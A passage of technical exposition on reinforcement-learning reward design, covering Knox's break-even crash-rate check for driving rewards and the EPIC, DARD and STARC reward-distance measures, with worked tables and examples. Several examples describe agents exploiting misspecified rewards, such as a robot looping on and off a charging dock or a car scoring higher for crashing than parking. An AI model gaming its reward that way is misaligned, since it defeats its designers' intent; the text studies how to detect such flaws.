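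The one loophole came from Jaritz and colleagues (2018), who trained a car in a racing game. They acknowledged that the car didn't find the best line around the track, partly because it got more reward for staying in the middle. Knox and colleagues suspect that there were no blatant loopholes because designers working by trial and error had already caught them.

### The break-even crash rate

Knox says the most powerful way he knows to find faults in a reward is to look for outcomes that it ranks in the wrong order. For driving, he and his co-authors used three outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. From best to worst, they are completing the trip, staying parked, and driving well until the car crashes halfway.

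One of the rewards Knox and colleagues checked comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit, and they left out discounting.

| Outcome | Steps | Cost of time | Final reward | Return |
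|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trip | 20 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

The three returns are in the right order. But a real car doesn't choose between a certain success and a certain crash. It sets out with some chance of each, so the next step is to find the chance of success, p, at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

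0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. Driving therefore scores the same as parking when the car crashes on 16.5% of its trips, and any policy that crashes less often scores higher than parking. For the made-up vehicle with rewards of 10, 0 and −50, the break-even crash rate is almost the same, at 16.7%.

To compare the break-even point with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it to a distance per collision. At that point the car completes 0.835/0.165 = 5.06 trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. The path across the intersection is about 20 metres long, so the car travels 5.56 × 20, or about 111 metres, per collision.

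The human figures are for police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre and those in their fifties least often. Knox and colleagues also estimated a rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the sober rate by 37. They treat the rates for sober and drunk teenagers as very rough bounds on the risk society accepts, since US law allows sober teenagers to drive but not drunk ones.

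None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager. The strictest came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, and broke even at 1.02 km per collision. (The survey's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but the appendix's own definition of the reward gives about −2,342, which leads to 1.02 km.) According to Knox and colleagues, this break-even crash rate is 2,000 times the drunk teenager's. That means the teenager drives around 2,000 km per collision, and the intersection reward's break-even crash rate is roughly 18,000 times the teenager's. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the human figures leave out minor bumps that nobody reports to the police, but such bumps could hardly explain a gap this large.

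The other seven rewards have no break-even point, because a car that is certain to crash halfway still scores higher than one that stays parked. For example, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) gave a car up to 5 points per tenth of a second for its speed and subtracted 10 points for a collision. At the highest-scoring speed, the car makes up the collision penalty in about a fifth of a second. Parking loses 0.1 points per step, or 50 over the full time limit, so crashing at the very start, which loses about 11, also scores higher than never moving. One of the seven is the racing-game reward, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be held to real-world safety standards.

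The seven rewards that rank the outcomes incorrectly all include shaping, while the two that rank them correctly, LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward, do not. With only nine rewards this could be chance, but a plausible reason is that most of the seven give positive reward for speed or progress on every step, so the reward from half a trip far exceeds the penalty for the crash. LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward give no positive reward along the way.

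### How much depends on the assumptions

Knox and colleagues had to guess some speeds and path lengths, and such choices can strongly affect the break-even rate. Isele and colleagues also used a 60-second limit at intersections where the car's view was blocked. With that limit, a parked car's return falls to −3, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even crash rate rises from 16.5% to 35%. If a car that never sets out scores 0 instead, as Knox and colleagues assumed for a highway task, the rate falls to 7%. All these rates are far too high for a real road, so the conclusion is the same in each case.

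A designer can use the same equation to set the penalty. For the intersection reward to break even at 2,000 km per collision, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. Knox warns that a learning algorithm may undo such a penalty by clipping rewards to a fixed range. With a range of −1 to 1, the penalty for a collision would be only as large as the reward for a successful crossing.

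A more common worry is that a realistic crash penalty would stop the car from learning to drive. Early in training it crashes constantly, so it may correctly learn that staying parked is better and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The second approach is a form of shaping, but it leaves the final objective unchanged because it is temporary. They didn't test either remedy and list a demonstration as future work.

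Later experiments show that cars do get stuck in this way, but not always for this reason. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained with PPO on a reward with only a collision penalty ended up barely moving. Driving earns nothing under that reward, so staying still is the best policy, and the fault lies in the reward rather than the learning. Another baseline in the same paper, which rewards smooth driving, is closer to the worry. It drove comfortably but often overcautiously, because large safety penalties outweighed everything else.

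### What a pass or a failure means

These comparisons need a few judgements that everyone shares, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one. The risk check also needs a rough idea of how many crashes people accept. None of the comparisons needs an agent, demonstrations or a complete intended reward.

Passing both comparisons doesn't show that a reward is right. With a crash penalty of 180,000, the intersection reward would pass both, but it would still give a gentle crossing the same score as one that throws the passengers around, if both took the same time.

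A failure also doesn't measure how much harm the reward will do. Under the reward by Chen and colleagues, a completed trip earns 1,225 and a crash halfway earns 601.5, so an agent that can drive safely still earns more by doing so. Ranking a crash above parking might therefore do no harm on an easy route and a lot of harm on a route too dangerous for the agent to drive. The distance per collision measures the risk that the reward allows, not the regret.

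Knox and MacGlashan (2024) developed the approach further in *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, which describes ways to detect a misaligned reward and common causes of misalignment. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out that these tests give only a yes-or-no answer, and propose a graded score instead.

Knox's slides define a perfectly aligned reward as one that ranks every probability distribution over outcomes as the human stakeholder does. The driving survey tested only a couple of comparisons from that ranking. Knox suggests using such comparisons to design rewards as well as test them. The designer picks the simplest variables that separate success from failure, takes their weighted sum, and adjusts the weights until the reward ranks distributions as the stakeholder would.

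Choosing the variables for a reward function can be difficult. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would then get the same average reward as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the taxi that cancels. The two averages would stay equal whatever the weight on progress, so the reward function would need another term, such as a bonus for arriving.

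### Discounting and shaping

Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor, which determines which policies count as best, from the learning algorithm's, which designers often lower to make training more stable. For tasks that end, he recommends leaving out the task's discount factor, because people don't seem to discount future outcomes exponentially and an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. The learning algorithm can still use a discount factor.

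He also suggests working out how long a reward takes to shrink to a tenth of its value. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, this takes 22.9 seconds at a discount factor of 0.99 and about ten times as long at 0.999. At 0.9, which Liang and colleagues (2018) used for one of the surveyed driving systems, it takes 2.2 seconds. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 36 metres in that time.

A short horizon may do little harm when the car can still brake at the last moment, but it matters more for decisions that have to be made early. Someone deciding whether to set out in a snowstorm has to consider a collision that might happen half an hour later, and a discount factor of 0.99 gives that collision almost no weight.

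Like Booth and colleagues, Knox recommends keeping any shaping separate from the reward that defines the task. The designer can then plot the shaped and true returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is getting better at collecting bonuses and worse at the task. Only three of the eight closely examined driving papers with shaping reported any return, which made it hard to tell whether a car that kept crashing had failed to learn or had learned the behaviour its reward favoured.

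### Driving rewards since the survey

Newer driving rewards still contain many of the same terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists heading alignment and smooth steering as common terms. It also describes a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car receives this bonus too, so if the bonus is large enough that driving earns less reward in total, the best policy is to stay parked until time runs out.

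*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward function that rewards distance covered along the lane and speed, and penalises crashing and being away from the lane's centre. Distance covered in a step is roughly speed multiplied by time, so two terms reward nearly the same thing. A car parked in the middle of its lane gets zero reward, so to check the order of outcomes, a designer would only have to ask whether the reward for half a trip is larger than the crash penalty.

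Language models tend to write similar terms. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) analysed 200 rewards that a language model wrote for a racing game. One of the ten most common kinds of term rewarded staying near the centre of the track, the same incentive that kept Jaritz and colleagues' car off the best racing line.

Some recent work is closer to what Knox recommends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that designers still typically use a weighted sum of terms, and advises them to decide first what counts as completing the task and then add only the terms they need. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one driving policy on a reward with terms only for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and another on a reward that adds lane centring, alignment, comfort and more. The collision coefficient is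 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one. These coefficients can't be judged alone, because the crash rate each one allows also depends on the rewards for completing a trip and for staying parked.

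## Measuring the distance between two rewards without training an agent

Comparing crash rates tests a reward on two or three imagined outcomes. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures how far apart two rewards are over a large collection of transitions and gives the result as a single number, also without training an agent. To use it, the designer needs another reward to compare with the specified one, and in the paper's main test that is the true reward.

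The usual alternative is the rollout method, which trains a policy on the reward and examines what it does. In an early version of the paper, Gleave and colleagues use a fruit-buying robot to show how a bad reward can pass this test. The robot's user likes apricots, tolerates plums and can't stand durians. If the reward ranks apricots first, durians second and plums last, the robot correctly buys apricots in a well-stocked shop, but it buys durians when the apricots run out. The rollout method can also reject a good reward because training went badly. EPIC avoids these false negatives because it involves no reinforcement learning.

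### Removing the shaping

A plain correlation between two rewards can be badly misleading. The delivery robot's pick-up and delivery rewards had a correlation of −0.25, although they differed only by potential-based shaping. EPIC therefore removes the shaping from both rewards before comparing them. The method of Gleave and colleagues needs two averages. Let M(x) be the average reward for going from state x to a random state by a random action, and let M̄ be the average of M(x) when x is random too. All the random states come from the same distribution. EPIC replaces each reward R with

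C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

The last term is a constant, while the two before it depend on where the transition ends and where it starts.

To see why this works, suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, so that every reward has gained γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Write c for the average potential of a random state. The four terms then change as follows:

- R(s, a, s′) gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s);
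- γM(s′) gains γ²c − γΦ(s′);
- −M(s) gains −γc + Φ(s);
- −γM̄ gains −γ²c + γc.

These add up to zero, so the shaping does not change C(R). The terms in c cancel because every random state comes from the same distribution and so has the same average potential.

The random states need not be reachable from s or s′ in one step. Gleave and colleagues defend this by arguing that a transition impossible in training may become possible after deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is then evaluated on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. A hand-written formula has a definite value everywhere, but that value may not make sense. For example, a reward for distance covered per step would give a car a large reward for jumping across town in one step.

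### Comparing what is left

EPIC then evaluates both processed rewards on transitions from a visitation distribution, which the designer chooses, and computes their Pearson correlation ρ. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, and neither does adding a constant, so both leave the distance alone.

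Suppose a robot is either in a hall or at its charging dock, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place. It should go to the dock and remain there, so the intended reward is 1 for every step that ends at the dock. One engineer proposes a reward of 4 for arriving at the dock and −4 for leaving it. Another proposes the 4 for arriving but no penalty for leaving. The discount factor is 0.5, all four transitions count equally, and a random state is equally likely to be the hall or the dock. The table gives each reward as written and, in brackets, its value after removing the shaping.

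| Move | Intended | Arriving 4, leaving −4 | Arriving 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1.5) |
| Hall to dock | 1 (0.5) | 4 (1) | 4 (1.5) |
| Dock to hall | 0 (−0.5) | −4 (−1) | 0 (0.5) |
| Dock to dock | 1 (0.5) | 0 (1) | 0 (−0.5) |

For instance, under the arrival-only reward, going from the hall to the dock earns 4. The average reward for going to a random place is 0 from the dock, 2 from the hall, and 1 overall. The processed value is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

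After this step, the reward that penalizes leaving is exactly twice the intended one, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. The arrival-only reward has a ρ of 0.45 and a distance of 0.53. It is harmful because the robot gets the most reward by stepping on and off the dock forever. Correlating the rewards as written would have given 0.71 for the harmless reward and 0.58 for the harmful one, which hardly separates them.

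EPIC deliberately allows a distance of 0 between rewards that look different. A true metric forbids this, so EPIC is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends pseudometrics for this reason. EPIC keeps the other useful properties of a metric, including symmetry.

Gleave and colleagues calculated exact distances between rewards in their three-by-three gridworld. The distance was 0 between "Sparse" and "Dense", which are equivalent, 0.27 between "Path" and "Cliff", and 0.37 between "Sparse" and "Cliff".

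Path and Cliff have the same best policy when every move goes where the agent intends, so someone using the rollout method could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent. But Cliff penalises the agent for entering the bottom row. If the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff follows the top row instead of the middle one, to stay away from the edge. The distance reflects this difference even though nobody has simulated slipping.

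### What the distance says about regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

The size is the reward's root-mean-square value over the visitation distribution. K is a number large enough that, at every time step, the best policy for either reward makes each transition at most K times as often as it occurs in the visitation distribution. If one of these policies makes a transition that the distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

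The 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. The first 2 appears because the proof compares the two rewards' returns twice, as in the simpler bound on regret. The second appears because EPIC is half the root-mean-square difference between the processed rewards, once they have the same scale. The 4 appears because removing the shaping adds three terms, each no larger than the original reward, so the result can be up to four times as large.

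For the arrival-only reward at the charging dock, K is 4 because the robot should always stay at the dock, but staying there makes up only a quarter of the distribution. The intended reward's size is 0.71, so the bound is 16 × 4 × 0.71 × 0.53/0.5, or about 48. But no policy can lose more than 2, and a robot that starts in the hall and steps on and off the dock loses 0.67.

The bound is less useful on the gridworld, which has nine cells and five actions, giving 45 combinations with a weight of 1/45 each. A policy that settles in one cell repeats the same transition, so K can be 45. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.27, the bound is 16 × 45 × 0.27/0.01, or about 19,000 times the reward's size. The largest possible difference between two policies' returns is only about 950 times that size, which occurs when all of the reward is on two transitions, one good and one bad. For the bound to fall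 below that maximum, the distance would have to be below about 0.013, which requires a correlation above 0.9996.

The theorem therefore shows that zero distance means zero regret, provided the distribution covers what the best policies do, but it doesn't give a usable figure for regret at a distance of 0.27. Skalse and colleagues later proved that no measure of EPIC's type bounds worst-case regret when regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns.

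A large distance doesn't prove that a reward will do harm, either. Gleave and colleagues point out that if an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so no reward can cause regret. Every distance that ignores the environment has this limitation.

### Two simpler distances

The paper also tests two other, more obvious ways to compare rewards. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) skips the first step of EPIC. It calculates each trajectory's return under both rewards, correlates the two lists of returns and converts the correlation to a distance with EPIC's formula.

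This takes little compute, and it handles shaping correctly if all runs share the same starting state and the same final state. It can fail when the starting state varies. Suppose the delivery robot starts on the ground floor some days and on the top floor on others. Adding a huge potential to the ground floor under both rewards makes the starting floor account for nearly all the variation in returns, so the distance approaches 0 however much the rewards differ. If the two potentials have opposite signs, the distance approaches 1.

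Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) finds the rescaled or shaped version of one reward with the smallest average difference from the other reward. It then divides this difference by the average difference between an all-zero reward and that other reward. The search is exact in a small gridworld, but elsewhere it uses gradient descent, which may not find the best match. The result can also depend on which reward comes first.

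Both weaknesses appeared when Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written rewards for simulated tasks. In a task where an agent on a line has to reach a goal, EPIC correctly measured a sparse reward and a shaped version of it as equivalent, while ERC gave a large distance between them. The 95% confidence intervals were less than 0.02 wide for EPIC and ERC but up to 0.3 wide for NPEC. For two simulated walking robots, the NPEC estimates often exceeded 1, which should be impossible.

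ERC detected a similarity that EPIC missed. On a one-legged hopping robot, EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they had nothing in common. ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. Gleave and colleagues still advise against using ERC alone.

### Testing the distance in a maze

The main experiment tests whether a small distance predicts a good policy. In PointMaze, an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned several rewards in one maze, measured their distances from the true reward, and trained policies on them from scratch, both in that maze and in another with the wall moved.

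One reward came from regression, which fits a network to examples of the true reward, and another came from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories. Two more came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations while also training a policy. One AIRL reward could depend only on the state, and the other could also depend on the action. A program that knew the true reward generated all the training data, so the data contained no human errors.

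The table shows average results from the later version of the paper. It gives EPIC distances over transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches randomly between the two. Returns are under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
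| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside for now, the two rewards within 0.1 of the true reward led to good policies in both mazes, and the two at 0.4 or more led to bad ones. This supports EPIC, but none of these four rewards falls between 0.1 and 0.4, so we can't tell from them whether a reward in that range, such as one at 0.2, is safe.

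The returns also show how noisy rollouts are. With the wall moved, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons had a return of −5.04, better than the −6.59 of policies trained on the true reward. Return is measured with the true reward, so the difference must come from how well the policies learned.

In the first version of the paper, new policies trained on the AIRL reward for states and actions scored −6.91 in the training maze, close to the −5.99 for the true reward. With the wall moved, they scored −28.5. Someone who saw only the scores from the training maze would have approved the reward, but its distance from the true reward, measured only in that maze, was already 0.55.

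When the researchers repeated the experiment with nine random seeds, this type of reward failed in both mazes, although the policy that AIRL trained alongside it still scored −5.05 in the training maze. The distance was large in both sets of runs, but the reward passed the rollout test in one and failed it in the other. The rollout result also depended on which policy was evaluated.

Gleave and colleagues explain that such a reward could arise from memorising the expert's route and giving reward only for states the expert visited. The agent would behave perfectly in the training maze but run straight into the wall after it moved.

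### Choosing the transitions

Mirage shows how EPIC can go wrong. Its distance from the true reward is almost zero over the expert's transitions. Over random ones it is 0.017, lower than for any learned reward. But training on Mirage leads to returns of around −30. Only the mixture gives a high distance, 0.397. The low distances mean that Mirage agrees with the true reward almost everywhere the expert goes and on most of what the random policy visits, so the two rewards must disagree where neither policy goes often.

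For the four learned rewards, changing among these three distributions altered the EPIC distance by less than a factor of two. The same changes altered NPEC by a factor of more than 150 for the reward from comparisons, and ERC by a factor of 37 for the regression reward. EPIC was less stable in another test, in which the researchers confined a random agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The regression reward, the best by the other measures, had an EPIC distance of 0.705, worse than the AIRL reward for states and actions, at 0.558.

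The delivery robot shows why rare events are a particular problem. Suppose it makes a delivery on 5% of the steps in the data, and each state records whether the robot has just delivered or broken something. Removing the shaping then only subtracts an average, so we can calculate the EPIC distance between the engineer's reward (−1 per breakage) and the manager's (−10) directly:

| Breakages in the data | EPIC distance |
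|---|---|
| One for each delivery | 0.32 |
| One for every 500 deliveries | 0.19 |
| One for every 5,000 deliveries | 0.06 |
| None | 0 |

The regret from training on the engineer's reward is 6 in every row, because it depends on what the fast policy does in the building, not on the data. A distance of 0.06 would have looked excellent in the maze.

Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers all plausible transitions, and often use a random policy to get one. Adding implausible transitions makes K larger and weakens the bound on regret. For a task with rare disasters, random actions may not be enough, and a designer would do better to add examples of the disasters. The designer needs some idea of what could go wrong to do this, but doesn't need to demonstrate the task.

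### Without a reference reward

A designer without the true reward can still measure the distances between candidate rewards. If two candidates are at distance 0 over a broad set of transitions, the designer doesn't need to choose between them based on the behaviour they reward, and can pick whichever trains faster. If two are far apart, the designer can look for the transitions that account for the difference.

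Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping candidates into clusters, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods produced it. This works only if the methods lead to different mistakes. Most of the Hungry Thirsty experts made the same mistake of scoring states instead of adding up rewards, so agreement among them would have been weak evidence. It is safer to inspect one member of a cluster closely and apply the conclusions to its near neighbours.

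Another option is to use the task metric as the reference, since EPIC doesn't need a reward that an agent can easily learn from. Hungry Thirsty makes this easy to try, because its rewards depend only on the state and EPIC again reduces to a plain correlation, this time between two lists of four numbers. With equal weight on each state, these are the distances from the metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]:

| Reward | Distance | What happened |
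|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 0 | Averaged 76,000 over two learning rates |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.38 | Valid in one layout, invalid in the other |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] | 0.40 | Averaged 82,000 over the same learning rates |
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.52 | Best policy stays at the water forever |

The distance identifies the reward that is equivalent to the metric but written differently, and it ranks the worst reward last. But the reward at 0.38 has the same distance whether its best policy works or stays by the water and goes hungry, because moving the food doesn't change the four numbers. Training also went better with the reward at 0.40 than with the one at 0. A designer could reasonably use the distance to decide which candidates to examine first, but not to accept or reject them.

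Sometimes a reference reward exists but takes a lot of work to consult, as when a manager has to look at each transition and score it. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. The designer can therefore ask the manager for a limited number of scores, fit a stand-in reward to them, and compare every candidate with the stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the manager's reward and a candidate is 0.10 from the stand-in, the candidate is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the manager's reward. The designer also has to estimate how far the stand-in is from the manager's reward, so some of the manager's scores should be used to check the stand-in instead of fitting it.

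Researchers have mostly used EPIC for benchmarks and for evaluating learned rewards, according to *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022). That paper instead minimises the EPIC distance to find which of an agent's existing skills has the reward closest to a new task's. Any such search will favour rewards that agree with the reference on the sampled transitions and differ elsewhere, as Mirage does. A designer who uses EPIC to pick the best of many candidates should therefore measure the chosen reward again on transitions that were not used to choose it.

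## A distance that bounds the worst loss from above and below

EPIC's method of removing shaping also scores moves that no agent could make, and a learned reward's values for those moves are unreliable. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues address this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which mostly scores moves that can happen. A year later, Skalse and colleagues proposed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances that give both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss.

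### Scoring moves that can happen

DARD needs a model of the environment that predicts where each action leads. Let A be a random action, S′ a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ a state it could reach from s′ in one step. DARD replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

It then correlates the two processed rewards and converts the correlation to a distance, as EPIC does. Any shaping cancels out of the four terms. The last term is still imperfect, because the agent can reach S″ from s′ but perhaps not from S′. But s′ and S′ are at least close together, so the move is nearly possible.

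Wulfe and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. One of their rewards was a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and random noise on impossible ones. They learned two more, one by regression and one from comparisons between trajectories. The distances below are between each reward and the true reward, computed over transitions from a random policy.

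| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the noisy reward furthest from the true reward, although training on either gives an equally good policy. It also puts the reward from comparisons closer than the one from regression, although the reward from comparisons led to a far worse policy. DARD gets the order right, but its distances for a reward that works and one that loses more than half the return differ by only 0.014. Over transitions from an expert, the DARD distance of the good regression reward is 0.184, almost three times the bad reward's distance over random transitions. A designer therefore couldn't use the same cut-off for different data sets.

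In a second environment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. The regression reward's distance was 0.690 under EPIC, about the same as an unrelated reward's, and 0.028 under DARD. None of the rewards tested there led to a bad policy, so the result shows that DARD avoids false alarms but doesn't show whether it detects faulty rewards.

DARD did badly in PointMaze, the maze from EPIC's tests. On random transitions, a reward learned by regression had an EPIC distance of 0.015 but a DARD distance of 0.195. The agent moves so little in one step that all the moves near it earn almost the same reward, so subtracting the average of those rewards leaves mostly the learned reward's small errors. With time steps five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. This weakness matters in practice because short time steps and smooth rewards are common in robotics.

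### What DARD loses when the environment changes

DARD lacks EPIC's protection against reward errors on moves that become possible only after training. If a reward is wrong only on steps through a wall, and someone later removes the wall, a DARD distance measured beforehand would not reflect the error.

Errors in the transition model can cause a similar problem. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a model learned from driving data with few collisions. The model may never predict a collision, so two rewards that differ only on collisions could appear equivalent. Adding some collisions to the data on which DARD compares the rewards would reveal the difference, even with the faulty model. If two rewards are equivalent on every possible transition, no model error can make them look different, because the shaping cancels out regardless of which states the model predicts.

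### STARC in three steps

In a known environment, moving reward among an action's possible next states is as harmless as shaping, provided that the action's average reward stays the same. EPIC and DARD leave such changes in, while STARC removes them. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping or by moving reward among an action's possible next states.
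2. Divide the result by its size, using any norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares. This removes the scale. A reward that is zero everywhere stays zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, again with a norm or something equivalent to one.

For the first step, Skalse and colleagues suggest value-adjusted levelling (VAL). The designer picks any fixed policy π, which need not be good. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under π. Then

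c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average runs over the states that action a actually leads to, so only the action's expected reward matters. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the added terms. The result measures how much better or worse action a is than π's usual behaviour in that state.

The designer doesn't need the transition probabilities for this, because running π in the environment or a simulator is enough to estimate V. But *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as planning one, and reward distances were meant to avoid that computation.

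### What the two theorems guarantee

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the returns of a policy π under the intended reward R₁ and the specified reward R₂. Let the range be the highest possible J₁ minus the lowest, and let d be the STARC distance between the two rewards. For finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the worst loss in terms of d.

**Upper bound.** There is a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards and every pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

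J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × d

**Lower bound.** There is a constant L above zero such that, for every pair of rewards, at least one pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range × d

The upper bound covers any switch from one policy to another that scores at least as well on the specified reward. If d is small, no such switch can lose much of the range of intended return. One such switch is from the policy that is best under the intended reward to the one that is best under the specified reward, so the bound also applies to regret. The lower bound means that if d is large, some such switch does lose a lot. Training may never make that switch, so a large d shows only that a harmful change is possible without lowering the specified reward.

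U and L depend on the environment and the norms, but not on the rewards. The theorems prove that these constants exist but don't give their values, so converting a distance of 0.2 into a percentage of lost return takes further work.

Together, the bounds also imply that any two such distances differ by at most a constant factor. Let W be the largest loss over all the permitted switches, as a share of the range. If distances d₁ and d₂ both satisfy both theorems, with constants L₁, U₁, L₂ and U₂, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and by the same argument d₂ is at most U₁/L₂ times d₁. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards.

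### The hall and the dock

We can check this by hand with the charging robot from the EPIC example. The robot starts in the hall, the discount factor is still 0.5, and the intended reward is still 1 for every step that ends at the dock. Going to the dock and staying there returns 2, stepping on and off the dock forever returns 1.33, and never leaving the hall returns 0, so the range of returns is 2.

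Suppose an engineer's reward is 4 for arriving at the dock and −3 for leaving it. Let the policy π choose at random between staying and moving. Its values under the engineer's reward are V(hall) = 2.25 and V(dock) = −1.25, so moving from the hall to the dock has a standard-form reward of 4 − 2.25 + 0.5 × (−1.25) = 1.125. The same calculation gives the standard-form rewards for the other moves.

| Move | Intended, standard form | Engineer's, standard form | Engineer's, after dividing by its size |
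|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | −0.5 | −1.125 | −0.618 |
| Hall to dock | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.618 |
| Dock to hall | −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.343 |
| Dock to dock | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.343 |

The intended reward already has size 1. Squaring the differences between its column and the last column, adding them up and taking the square root gives a distance of 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 2. The next table repeats the calculation for other penalties, with both losses given as shares of the range.

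| Penalty for leaving | STARC distance | Worst loss over all pairs of policies | Loss between the two best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 17% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 33% | 0 or 33% (a tie) |
| 1 | 0.85 | 43% | 33% |
| 0 | 1.05 | 50% | 33% |

In every row except the first, the worst loss is between 0.48 and 0.60 times the distance, so either one gives a fair estimate of the other. The loss between the best policies, however, stays at zero until the penalty falls to 2, then jumps to one third.

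With a penalty of 3, the best policy under the reward is the one the designer wants, but the distance isn't zero because the reward scores some worse policies incorrectly. For example, a robot that waits in the hall, leaving with probability 5/7 at each step, and then stays at the dock has a specified return of 3.33. The robot that steps on and off forever has the same specified return, but its intended return is only 1.33, compared with 1.67 for the first robot. Perfect training would choose neither policy, but training that stops early might settle on the worse one.

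In this building, STARC distances are exactly twice EPIC distances because every move is possible and no action's outcome depends on chance. This ratio no longer holds once some moves are impossible or an action's outcome is uncertain.

### Rewards that EPIC and DARD misjudge

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can be almost identical under EPIC and yet rank policies in opposite order. A delivery robot illustrates their construction. Half of its customers are at home, whatever the robot does. The manager's reward adds 1 if the next customer is at home and subtracts 1 if not. It also adds 0.01 if the robot closes the door quietly and subtracts 0.01 if it slams the door. The engineer's reward is the same, except that it adds 0.01 for slamming the door and subtracts 0.01 for closing it quietly.

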